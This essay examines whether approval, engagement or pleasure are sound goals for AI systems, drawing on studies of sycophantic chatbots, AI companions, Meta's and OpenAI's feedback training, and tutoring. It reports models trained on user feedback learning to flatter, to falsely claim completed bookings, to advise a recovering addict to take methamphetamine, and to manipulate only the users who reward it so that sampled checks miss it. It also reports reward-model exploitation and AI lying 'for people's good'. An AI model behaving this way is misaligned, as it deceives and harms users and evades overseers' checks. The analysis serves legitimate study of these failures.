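The approval that technology companies collect from users is usually a quick reaction rather than a considered judgment. A user taps a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply, scores a conversation out of five, or just keeps typing, and engineers use these signals to shape the next version of the system. Systems tuned to please people in the moment are the closest anyone has come to building an AI whose goal is human pleasure.

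### What a thumbs-up records

Approval is reacting favourably to something at the time, pleasure is enjoying how it feels, and benefit is being better off because of it. Hedonists and their critics disagree about what benefit consists of, but neither side equates it with approval. Hedonists count the pleasure and pain in a user's whole life, most of which is spent away from the app.

| Signal | What it records | How it can miss pleasure | How it can miss benefit |
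|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | One voluntary reaction to one reply | Many people who enjoy a reply never tap anything | A user can approve of a false answer |
| Rating | A judgement of quality, made afterwards | A useful but unwelcome answer can score well | The user may not yet know whether the advice worked |
| Time spent | Behaviour | Bored or compulsive users stay too | A good answer may end the conversation |

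Of the three measures, time spent is the least closely tied to what users feel. Carruthers kept playing solitaire although it bored him, and a company that judged its games by hours played would have counted this as a success.

How a company adds up these signals also matters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta measures engagement with chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. "Breadth" is the average share of periods in which users engage at all. "Depth" is total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at least once. Suppose three people spend 60, 60 and 6 minutes with a chatbot, so that depth is 42 minutes. If the third person stops using it, depth rises to 60 minutes, although nobody spends more time with it. Hibbard warned of this effect when he objected to a machine that maximises average happiness. Meta could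 detect the loss of the third user because breadth would fall.

### A quarrel and a flattering chatbot

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with its users too readily or to flatter them. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether models agree with factual mistakes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how often models endorse users' actions and how this affects the users. They published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title in 2026.

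Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and found that on average the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They picked 2,000 posts where the vote had gone against the author, and the models sided with the author in 51 per cent of them.

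The figures for other kinds of question include only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. The typical model gave such a reply to only 885 of 3,027 general advice questions. When the researchers counted the vaguer replies in other ways, models still endorsed users more than people did. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the percentages describe models that developers have since replaced.

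The experiments on people bear more directly on whether approval is a good goal. In the most realistic of them, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable, or to one instructed to treat it as neither. Those who talked to the flattering version were surer than the other group that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by about half a point, or 10 per cent. They also rated the replies 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

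In two experiments, another 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 28 per cent in one experiment and 21 per cent in the other. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. In one of the experiments, the researchers told some readers that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Readers trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

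Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so they can say that the replies caused these differences. It is harder to tell how much of the difference flattery caused, because the comparison chatbot told people that they had behaved badly, and some of the gap may come from this criticism making them more willing to apologise. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement.

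In the experiment with real quarrels, the researchers chose ambiguous disputes and heard only one side, so some participants may have been in the right and owed no apology. This is less likely in the imagined quarrels, because Reddit readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

The replies that people scored higher also left them less willing to mend a relationship, so training a system on those scores would push it towards such replies. A hedonist can accept that this is a problem, because an unresolved quarrel is likely to make two people unhappy for some time, and a score given a few minutes after the conversation can't include that unhappiness.

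### Three weeks of feeling understood

A single conversation can't show whether users later become unhappy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups each used a different version of a chatbot, which affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three versions ran on a GPT-4o model from November 2024.

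People who talked to the affirming chatbot felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and felt more understood. Of these reactions, only feeling understood grew over the three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to their friends and family.

People with the affirming chatbot also became less satisfied with their real social contact, though they spent no less time with others. Their average satisfaction was 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among people whose chatbot stayed neutral. This drop was statistically associated with a smaller gap between how well participants felt understood by other people and by the chatbot. Other people scored 0.56 points higher than the neutral chatbot, but only 0.13 points higher than the affirming one.

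The loss is small, and the researchers had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. The questions about social satisfaction came weekly, but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The trial can therefore show that an affirming chatbot leaves people less socially satisfied than a neutral one does, but not that they would have been better off with no chatbot.

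The neutral version also helps address the doubt about Cheng's experiments. In an extra study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that flattery looks more harmful when compared with a disapproving chatbot than with a neutral one. It doesn't contradict Cheng's result, because the study didn't measure willingness to apologise.

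This trial comes close to testing a hedonic target, since it recorded how people felt after each session as well as later. People felt best right after talking to the affirming chatbot. Over the three weeks, though, the three chatbots did not differ in their effect on users' general mood, and the affirming one left people enjoying their friends a little less. So even if a designer cares only about pleasure, which system looks best can depend on how long they measure it. Suppose each of twelve flattering conversations gives a woman one extra unit of pleasure, but for sixty days afterward she gets a quarter of a unit less each day from her friends' company. She gains 12 units and loses 15, but an AI that learned only from the conversations would record only the gain.

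The trial supports Hibbard's decision to weight long-term happiness heavily. It is not evidence that anything besides pleasure was lost, because the loss it found was in satisfaction.

Letting people choose doesn't solve the problem. In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and said which they would most want to keep talking to. Just under 55 per cent picked the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it had understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective. People apparently knew roughly what each version offered, and more of them wanted to feel understood.

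### Wanting a companion

AI companions are systems with which people form something like a friendship or a romance. Some are designed to hold people's attention, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. The paper also describes a user of the companion app Replika who worried about what would become of his chatbot if he died, and who found it hard to face talking to it again. A developer who measures only time spent can't tell a user who stays out of worry from one who is having fun.

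Brain research distinguishes wanting something from liking it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split in people's responses to AI companions, using randomised trials with about 3,500 people. They found a direction in a language model's internal activity that made the model behave more as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They could give people different doses of this behaviour by pushing the activity along that direction by different amounts.

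Talking to the relationship-seeking versions increased people's interest in having an AI companion in future by 5.83 percentage points. The effect was largest for moderately relationship-seeking versions and smaller for the most insistent ones. Users who felt more distress at parting from the chatbot were also more interested in a future companion. This is only a correlation, and people who were already lonely may well score high on both.

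These results don't cleanly separate wanting from liking. People found the moderately relationship-seeking chatbots most appealing, so attachment and appeal rose and fell together across the doses. The results over time give a stronger hint that wanting and liking can separate. After a month of use, people still showed signs of wanting the chatbot, but Kirk's team found no benefit to their psychological or social health. A hedonist would want to know whether the conversations stayed pleasant, because a month of enjoyable evenings is worth something even if it doesn't improve anyone's health.

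Researchers can easily misread behaviour, as one measure in the trials shows. They counted saying goodbye to the chatbot as a sign of attachment. But people also said goodbye unusually often to the most aloof versions, so on average the relationship-seeking chatbots did not get a significantly larger share of farewells. Some users of the aloof versions may have said goodbye out of politeness, or because they were glad to leave.

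Knox and colleagues propose judging whether an AI companion harms someone by asking whether that person would have been better off without it or with a more responsibly designed one. They list reduced emotional wellbeing, reduced autonomy and reduced contact with the physical world as separate possible harms, citing Nozick for the last. They also distinguish serving what a user wants now from serving what the user wants to want, which differ for a smoker who would rather stop. They offer the harms as untested hypotheses and accept that companions might also improve people's mood, autonomy and human relationships. Researchers testing for the proposed harms would have to measure more than mood, because a trial that recorded only mood could not detect a companion that kept its users cheerful while slowly taking over their decisions.

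### When the signal becomes the goal

In the experiments with people, researchers told the chatbots how to behave. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied whether a system would learn to flatter by itself if developers rewarded it for approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users, and it learned to do whatever earned good feedback. As a booking assistant, it told users it had made reservations when it hadn't. As a counsellor, it told a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week.

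In one variation, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded such replies. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who checked an ordinary sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem. When the team used a second model to filter harmful replies out of the training data, the first model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

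Language models simulated the users in this study, and the trained model was tiny by current standards. The study can show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often real people would reward it.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and within days users were posting examples of it praising bad ideas and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update after less than a week. It wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

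Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and people who tried the new model in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and launched the model based on the positive results. The episode is weaker evidence than an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and investigated itself. It does show that the same public can approve of a model's individual replies but object to its overall character, and thumbs-up ratings measure only approval of individual replies.

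Nie and colleagues at Meta came to distrust thumbs-up signals for more technical reasons. They trained 15 successive versions of the company's character chatbots, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. The team also built models to predict whether users would, for example, give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable for direct optimisation.

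Users often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. If a chatbot asks about allergies before suggesting a recipe, the question gets no credit for the good recipe that follows, so a system trained on this signal would learn to answer at length without asking. Users also tend to rate replies at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good nights, which teaches the predictor to reward flattery. The engineers saw this as the same problem OpenAI had found. The mix of positive and negative reactions also differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making pictures, so the predictor can score a reply by its topic and ignore its quality. And a user who was already happy may approve of whatever comes next.

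Even a model that predicted every tap perfectly could make these errors. It would still favour long answers and warm goodbyes, because people tap on those. Meta used the predictions only as one of the scores for ranking sample replies before they entered the training data.

Even a carefully built reward can fail if developers optimise for it too hard, as Meta's twelfth version did. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with a usual range of 50 to 65. But on internal conversations the figure was only 43.7 per cent, and in a live test with users the depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The engineers took this as a sign that the new version had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and they set a rule that a new version should not outscore the old one more than 65 per cent of the time.

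The twelfth version fell short on engagement, which was the company's goal but is only a proxy for what matters to the user. A reward model's scores reflect a user's good only if the scores track engagement, engagement tracks enjoyment, and enjoyment tracks benefit. Meta's week-long tests checked only the first of these conditions. Of the eight versions released after launch, seven increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4 per cent in depth. The engineers judged the versions by engagement, safety and how well the models stayed in character. Those measures don't distinguish users who returned because the chatbot had cheered them up from users who couldn't keep away.

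*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, examined the second link, from engagement to what people say they want, on Twitter (now X). In the study, 806 users judged posts that the engagement-based ranking system had chosen for them, alongside the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The system's choices included more political posts that expressed anger or attacked the other side than the recent posts did, and these made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Users slightly preferred the system's choices overall, but did not prefer the political posts it chose.

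So the ranking partly served users and partly provoked them, and a single engagement score combines both effects. The researchers also tried ranking posts by whether users said they wanted to see them. This reduced angry and hostile posts, but seemingly partly by showing people fewer posts from the other political side. A user who cares about understanding politics may have lost something she valued, even though she got the posts she asked for and felt better.

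The audit measured how one ranking system changed the posts its users saw, and how the users judged those posts, so it can't show how a year of such posts affects anyone's life.

### Better practice, worse exams

A hedonist can say that each of these systems failed by the standard of pleasure. A critic of hedonism needs a result in which people felt at least as good, both at the time and over the long run, but still lost something such as knowledge or achievement, and the best candidate so far comes from a school.

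Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed mathematics material, the pupils practised it, and then they took a test on it without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that had hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away the answers.

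| Help during practice | Practice marks, compared with books and notes | Test marks, compared with books and notes | What pupils believed about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | No worse than with books and notes |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | No significant difference | Better than with books and notes |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the solution. They solved more problems during practice but learned less from them without realizing it. Pupils with the tutoring version learned about as much as those with books, but thought they had done better.

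The experiment is a small, real case like that of the businessman whose family deceived him. A pupil who used the ordinary chatbot could leave the test as satisfied as one who used books, despite having learned less mathematics. Pupils who used the tutoring chatbot felt they had accomplished more than the pupils with books, but they had not. Kraut holds that a sense of accomplishment is what makes a life go well, so on his view the tutoring chatbot gave its pupils something good, but if the accomplishment itself matters, it gave them a mistaken belief.

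The study still doesn't give the critic the case they need, because the researchers asked pupils how well they thought they had done, not how much they enjoyed the work. They also didn't follow the pupils' lives, and a hedonist will expect weak mathematics to reduce some pupils' pleasure later, through worse jobs or the shock of a final exam. On that view, marks matter as a means to pleasure, and the chatbot did harm by lowering them.

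The other studies fall short in different ways:

| Study | What it recorded about feelings | What it recorded about other goods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Nothing direct; people rated flattering replies higher | Less willingness to mend a quarrel |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Better mood after conversations, less satisfaction with other people | No significant change in humility or in time spent with others |
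| Kirk and colleagues | Appeal and attachment, with no gain in health after a month | More interest in an AI companion |
| Milli and colleagues | Worse feelings about political opponents | Nothing direct |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nothing direct; pupils didn't notice the loss | Lower test marks |

Researchers who found a loss in achievement or conduct hadn't measured pleasure, and those who followed people's feelings for weeks found a loss in feelings. So these studies don't show that anyone felt better but achieved less. The evidence is strong that immediate approval is a poor proxy for wellbeing, whichever theory of wellbeing is true, but it doesn't count for or against hedonism.

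Researchers could look for the missing case, in which an assistant leaves people just as happy but less capable. They might give some pupils an assistant that does their hard thinking for them and others one that makes them do it themselves, then ask both groups about their moods at random moments for several years while testing what they know and can do. If the first group turned out equally happy and much less capable, a hedonist could no longer say that the assistant had reduced their pleasure. The result would show that the two standards, pleasure and success, diverge in ordinary life, and roughly how often, which a designer choosing between them would need to know. Whether the less capable pupils were worse off would remain a question about value, since a hedonist could still answer that they had lost nothing, as hedonists say of the businessman.

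## Ways of writing down a goal that goes beyond pleasure

In a hypothetical case, a student on a university statistics course asks an AI tutor for finished answers to practice problems that don't count towards her grade. She enjoys getting the answers and learns nothing. We can assume her enjoyment here, but nobody measured how much the pupils in Turkey enjoyed their chatbots.

Her case is simple enough to test the main ways of writing down an AI's goal. The designers could have the tutor aim for her long-term pleasure, what she prefers now, what she would prefer after reflection, or a list of goods that includes knowledge. They could also describe how a good tutor behaves and leave the weighing to the AI.

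### Pleasure in the long run

Flattering chatbots give a hedonist reason to count pleasure over years rather than minutes. Hibbard took a step toward this by giving long-term happiness extra weight. In the refined version, the AI adds up all the pleasure and pain in a person's life, forecasting them from the facts rather than from what the person expects to enjoy.

Suppose that working through the problems would reduce the student's enjoyment by four units this term, and that understanding statistics would later add half a unit a year. To maximize her enjoyment, the tutor should teach her if the benefit will last more than eight years, and otherwise give her the answers. The decision depends entirely on forecasting how one problem sheet will affect a lifetime's pleasure, which nobody can do.

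*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an engineering plan for such a goal. It defines wellbeing more broadly than pleasure, to cover how well a person functions and how her life turns out. It proposes that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode whose training rewards long-term wellbeing instead of approval of the next reply.

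A good or bad outcome may arrive months after the conversation that caused it, so the system gets little information about which replies helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest three remedies, which need progressively more resources. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone consider another person's point of view. The second is to train another model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third is to follow up with people and favour whole conversations that led to less regret.

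One example is a user who keeps asking whether someone they like has lost interest. "They're probably just busy" is a harmless answer once, but repeating it over several weeks can keep the user from facing the truth. A system that scored each reply separately would not detect this harm.

The paper proposes such a mode but does not report any test of it. It cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their wellbeing did not improve, so there is room for improvement in such advice.

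Better forecasts would not satisfy a critic of hedonism. If the tutor knew that the student would be equally happy without ever understanding statistics, it would have no reason to teach her.

### Preferences as they are

Designers can avoid deciding what is good for people by giving people what they choose. Language-model developers already do something like this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare two replies and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Supporters say this produces assistants most people can use and like. Some also say that adding up everyone's preferences is more democratic than letting a company pick the values.

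Even a plain request needs some interpretation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to clean up her desktop and loses all her files. The student who asks her tutor for the answers makes a clearer request, and a tutor that follows her present preference will give them to her. But she also chose to take the course, and a system that learns only from her reactions to its replies has no information about that choice.

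In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences mix people's values with everything else that affects their choices, including addiction, fashion and social pressure. If a man puts his career before his family, his choices look the same whether he is ambitious or afraid of disappointing his father. A ranking of preferences also leaves out reasons. It can record that a woman puts her health first, but not that she does so to be there for her children.

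Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices people make under conditions such as addiction, or by correcting for bias and missing information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide what counts as a bias or as full information, and that preferences can't settle that question.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that even consistent, sincere preferences can damage a society. They cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job through personal connections was common. Fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. An AI that adapted to local practice would help people get jobs through connections, which would help keep the practice going.

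Only the question about bribes is directly about values. Someone who says that hiring through connections is common may hate it, so this figure is poor evidence of what people prefer. Kazeev and Phan themselves describe such attitudes as a rational response to bad institutions.

The paper proposes a minimum standard in place of preferences. The AI should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Local and individual preferences would decide the rest. The paper does not test this proposal.

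This standard doesn't settle the student's case, because it takes the goal from the user. A competent tutor would give her the answers if she wants a completed sheet, but not if she wants to learn. Either way, the tutor must not tell her that she has understood something when she hasn't.

### Preferences after reflection

Another approach is to ask what people would want if they knew and understood more. The student might change her mind if she saw how much her later courses depend on this one.

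Yudkowsky proposed the most ambitious version in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if "we knew more, thought faster" (quoted in Kazeev and Phan). "Extrapolated" means the AI starts from people as they are and works out what they would come to want. "Coherent" means it acts where those wishes agree. Muehlhauser and Helm favoured a similar idea, based on the desires people would have after ideal reflection.

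Such a goal would let designers build the machine without first deciding whether hedonism is true. If enough knowledge and reflection would convince everyone that only pleasure matters, the machine would pursue pleasure. If people would still care about real discoveries, it would pursue those as well. Greg Stock and Yudkowsky could have agreed to build it while disagreeing about the pill.

But they might not have agreed on how to do the extrapolation. Suppose the tutor imagines the student after she has heard a talk about careers in medical research, and that version of her wants to learn statistics. If it instead imagines her after a month of doing statistics all day, she may never want to see another equation. Both versions know more than she does now. The designers have to decide which one counts, and they can't check their decision against anything she has actually chosen.

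People may also still disagree after reflecting. Suppose three people rank three futures from best to worst. The first ranks them pleasure, knowledge, freedom, the second knowledge, freedom, pleasure, and the third freedom, pleasure, knowledge. Two of the three prefer pleasure to knowledge, two prefer knowledge to freedom, and two prefer freedom to pleasure. No future has majority support over both of the others, and more reflection might not change that.

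Kazeev and Phan object that Yudkowsky's goal can't guide an AI until someone has fully solved the problem of extrapolation, whereas developers can check accuracy against the facts today. They also worry that an idealised humanity might approve of some well-meant deceptions, in which case the AI would deceive people, which their own standard would forbid.

A supporter could ask what is wrong with a deception that everyone would approve of if they knew more. Kazeev and Phan defend honesty mainly as a means, because almost any goal is easier to achieve when people tell each other the truth. That defence allows for exceptions, so they need a further reason to forbid all deception, such as that nobody should trust an AI to recognise the exceptions.

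Nobody has carried out such an extrapolation for humanity. On a small scale, researchers can ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan consider this a real but partial improvement on asking for immediate reactions.

### A list of goods

A designer who accepts an objective list theory can write the list into the goal. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively support human flourishing. It compares today's safety work to psychology before the field began to study what makes lives go well. Safety work keeps systems away from known harms, but a system can avoid all of those and still do little good.

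The paper's account of flourishing draws on research by Tyler VanderWeele and covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. Under its proposal, people and communities would decide for themselves what flourishing means and which trade-offs to accept, and an AI would not maximise a single wellbeing score. The paper sets out a research programme and leaves much of the work of defining and testing the targets to later studies.

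To put a list to work, designers need weights. Suppose they score the tutor's options from 0 to 10 on three goods:

| | Enjoyment | Knowledge | Respect for her choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand over the answers** | 8 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| **Teach her** | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 |

With equal weights, the tutor hands over the answers. If knowledge counts double, teaching scores 23 and handing over the answers scores 18, so the tutor teaches. Two designers with the same list of goods but different weights can therefore build tutors that do opposite things. The way the goods combine also matters, as it did in the example with 100 units of resources.

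Measuring a goal that includes more than pleasure can reduce it to something much closer to a list of feelings. Anderson and colleagues suggest evaluating systems with established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Only the first of these is pleasure, but people fill in the questionnaire about themselves. Its accomplishment score therefore reflects how much they think they have achieved, which the pupils with the tutoring chatbot misjudged. An AI that maximised answers to such questions could leave people feeling very accomplished without having achieved anything.

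Laukkonen and colleagues also cite work that aims to define flourishing as a set of brain states. If flourishing were only a set of brain states, Nozick's experience machine could produce it.

### A written character

The companies that build the best-known assistants use long documents in ordinary language. Anthropic published its current one, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. Joe Carlsmith, one of its lead authors, had earlier looked for a general argument behind the fragility of value.

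The constitution gives Claude several things to consider when it helps someone: what the person is asking for, the deeper aim behind the request, standards they haven't mentioned, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. These borrow from most of the other kinds of goal. They have no numerical weights, so Claude has to judge each case.

Askell and colleagues want Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to use or rely on it more than is good for them. It should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in that way. In their example, which is close to the student's case, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she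 has said that she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account.

They also explain why they mostly prefer judgement to rules. If developers trained a model to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. They accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to check, so they keep a few absolute prohibitions.

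OpenAI gives its models less responsibility for deciding what is good. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. The models follow instructions in an order of authority, with some fixed rules and many defaults that users or developers can change. OpenAI argues that if its models obeyed only instructions that served the company's view of the social good, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should help without first demanding an ethical justification.

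OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The company itself has to keep that promise, since it chooses what to train for. Outside the Model Spec, OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions and set up an expert council on wellbeing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a further update to the rules in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers.

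Writing down a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, gives the example of a GPT-4o update that flattered users even though OpenAI's rules prohibited this at the time. OpenAI has since released tests that cover as many of its rules as possible, and reports that compliance has improved with newer models. A small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. These tests can show whether a model follows the rules, but not whether its users' lives go better.

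Edelman and colleagues object that ordinary language leaves too much open. Vague principles fail in unforeseen situations, as when an automated moderator bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. Developers then have to keep adding patches. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record in a structured form what someone values and why. A tutor's model might include the fact that a student is taking statistics because she wants to run clinical trials. They call early examples promising but the approach "still mostly theoretical".

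### One student, five tutors

The table shows how each goal applies to the original case and to a variation. In the variation, the student knows exactly what she would gain from understanding statistics and what she would have to give up to learn it, and she still doesn't want to.

| Goal | She asks for the answers | Fully informed, she still doesn't want to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run pleasure | Teach her if understanding will bring more enjoyment than the work costs | The same; her wish matters only as evidence of what she will enjoy |
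| Present preferences | Hand them over | Hand them over |
| Preferences after reflection | Teach her if she would want to learn once she knew what she was missing | Hand them over, if reflection only means having the facts |
| List of goods | Teach her if knowledge outweighs enjoyment and choice | Count her ignorance as a loss and weigh it against her choice |
| Written character, on Anthropic's wording | Find out whether she wants to improve, then give answers or hints | Hand them over, perhaps after mentioning a concern |

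In the original case, every goal except satisfying present preferences could, given suitable facts, lead the tutor to teach her, so a hedonist and an objective list theorist could both approve of what the same tutor does.

This variation distinguishes the three theories better. A desire theorist now sees nothing wrong with handing over the answers, because the person receiving them is knowingly getting what she wants. An objective list theorist thinks that person is missing something good. A hedonist agrees only if the person would have enjoyed her life more without the answers.

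Being fully informed is hard because nobody can know quite what it is like to understand statistics before learning some. A tutor might reasonably suggest that a student try one problem before deciding whether to study it. If she tries it and still says no, she has little left to find out.

The objective list theorist can think that the student's life would go better with more knowledge and still hold that the AI tutor should give her what she asked for. The recent proposals mostly allow for this. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, and a coach that challenges them. The informed student would choose the concierge. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some people will want a system that just follows instructions.

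If she were eleven, few people would leave the choice to her. Her age affects who should decide, though not whether knowledge is good for her.

### Overruling people for their own good

The most common objection to giving an AI goals beyond doing what people ask is that this invites paternalism. An AI meant to promote knowledge and good character has a reason to overrule anyone who would rather do something else. Laukkonen and colleagues share this worry and warn against systems that contain hidden moral assumptions and push everyone towards the same few values in the name of kindness. They answer that people may authorise an AI to hold them to their own long-term aims, but nobody else should set those aims for them.

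Anderson and colleagues add safeguards. Users would choose the role, the AI would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's goals, and the user could always overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people and want auditors to examine those too.

Consent works well for people who already know they need help, but a student who enjoys finished answers is the least likely to switch on the coach. Whether the company makes the coach or the concierge the default, it has partly decided for her. It can still make the setting easy to see and change.

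Rewarding an AI for results carries a more serious risk, which Kazeev and Phan call the paternalism loophole. Patients stick to a treatment better if they have exaggerated confidence in it, and runners train harder if someone overstates their chances. An AI scored only on outcomes would discover this and start lying to people for their own good. The tutor might tell the student that she has nearly solved a problem when she is nowhere near, because encouragement keeps her working. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the AI may do, not as one more good to weigh against the rest.

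Hedonic goals are also paternalistic. A tutor that maximised a student's lifelong pleasure would lie to her whenever lying made her happier overall, and would respect her choices only to the extent that she enjoyed making them. Goals based on people's present preferences come closest to avoiding paternalism, but a machine that learns those preferences from people's reactions learns to flatter people.

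### More goods, more proxies

A plural goal also needs more measurements. Someone has to ask people months later how things turned out, and many won't answer. The data are also sensitive, since they concern people's relationships and mental health. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge these problems and propose to collect as little data as possible from people who have agreed to it. They add that companies already shape people's lives by optimising for engagement, without measuring the long-term effects.

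Each new measurement is also a new proxy. Edelman and colleagues describe how a wish for real connection becomes a platform's target for daily active users and then for quarterly revenue, and how political pressure on schools narrows education to test scores. An AI tutor whose goal includes knowledge will probably aim at test scores too, and it could raise them by drilling the student on last year's exam questions.

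Kazeev and Phan reply that an outcome, unlike a human rater, can't be flattered. For example, a business either makes money or it doesn't. This advantage is real but smaller for goods like knowledge, because a tutor can raise a student's test score without improving the student's knowledge. Kazeev and Phan recognise the risk of gaming and suggest that evaluators set their measures in advance.

Designers can limit the damage from one bad measure by capping the points available for each measure. Suppose the tutor earns points for enjoyment, test results and the student's own progress reports. If it earns unlimited points for test results, and drilling raises them easily, it will drill and do nothing else. If each measure is capped at ten points, the tutor can earn no more than ten from drilling and has to attend to the other two measures. But it also stops being rewarded for real learning beyond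 that level.

Using several measures helps most if they fail in different ways. For example, it is hard to fake a student's exam result, her conversation with a human teacher a year later and her ability to analyse new data all at once. Three questionnaires about how much she feels she has learned could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Changing the desire instead of the world

Suppose the student has ten aims for the year and achieves four. If the tutor's goal is to raise the share of her aims that come true, it can either help her with the other six or talk her out of them. If it talks her out of them, the share rises from 40 to 100 per cent, though she has still achieved only four. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an extreme case, a machine that rewires people's desires.

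One remedy is to score the outcome by the aims she had at the start, so that dropping six of them doesn't raise the score. Everitt and colleagues used the same idea to stop an agent from rewriting its own reward function. But people's aims should sometimes change, and education is one way that happens. If she fell in love with statistics and became a statistician, that wouldn't count as a success for a tutor scored by her original ten aims.

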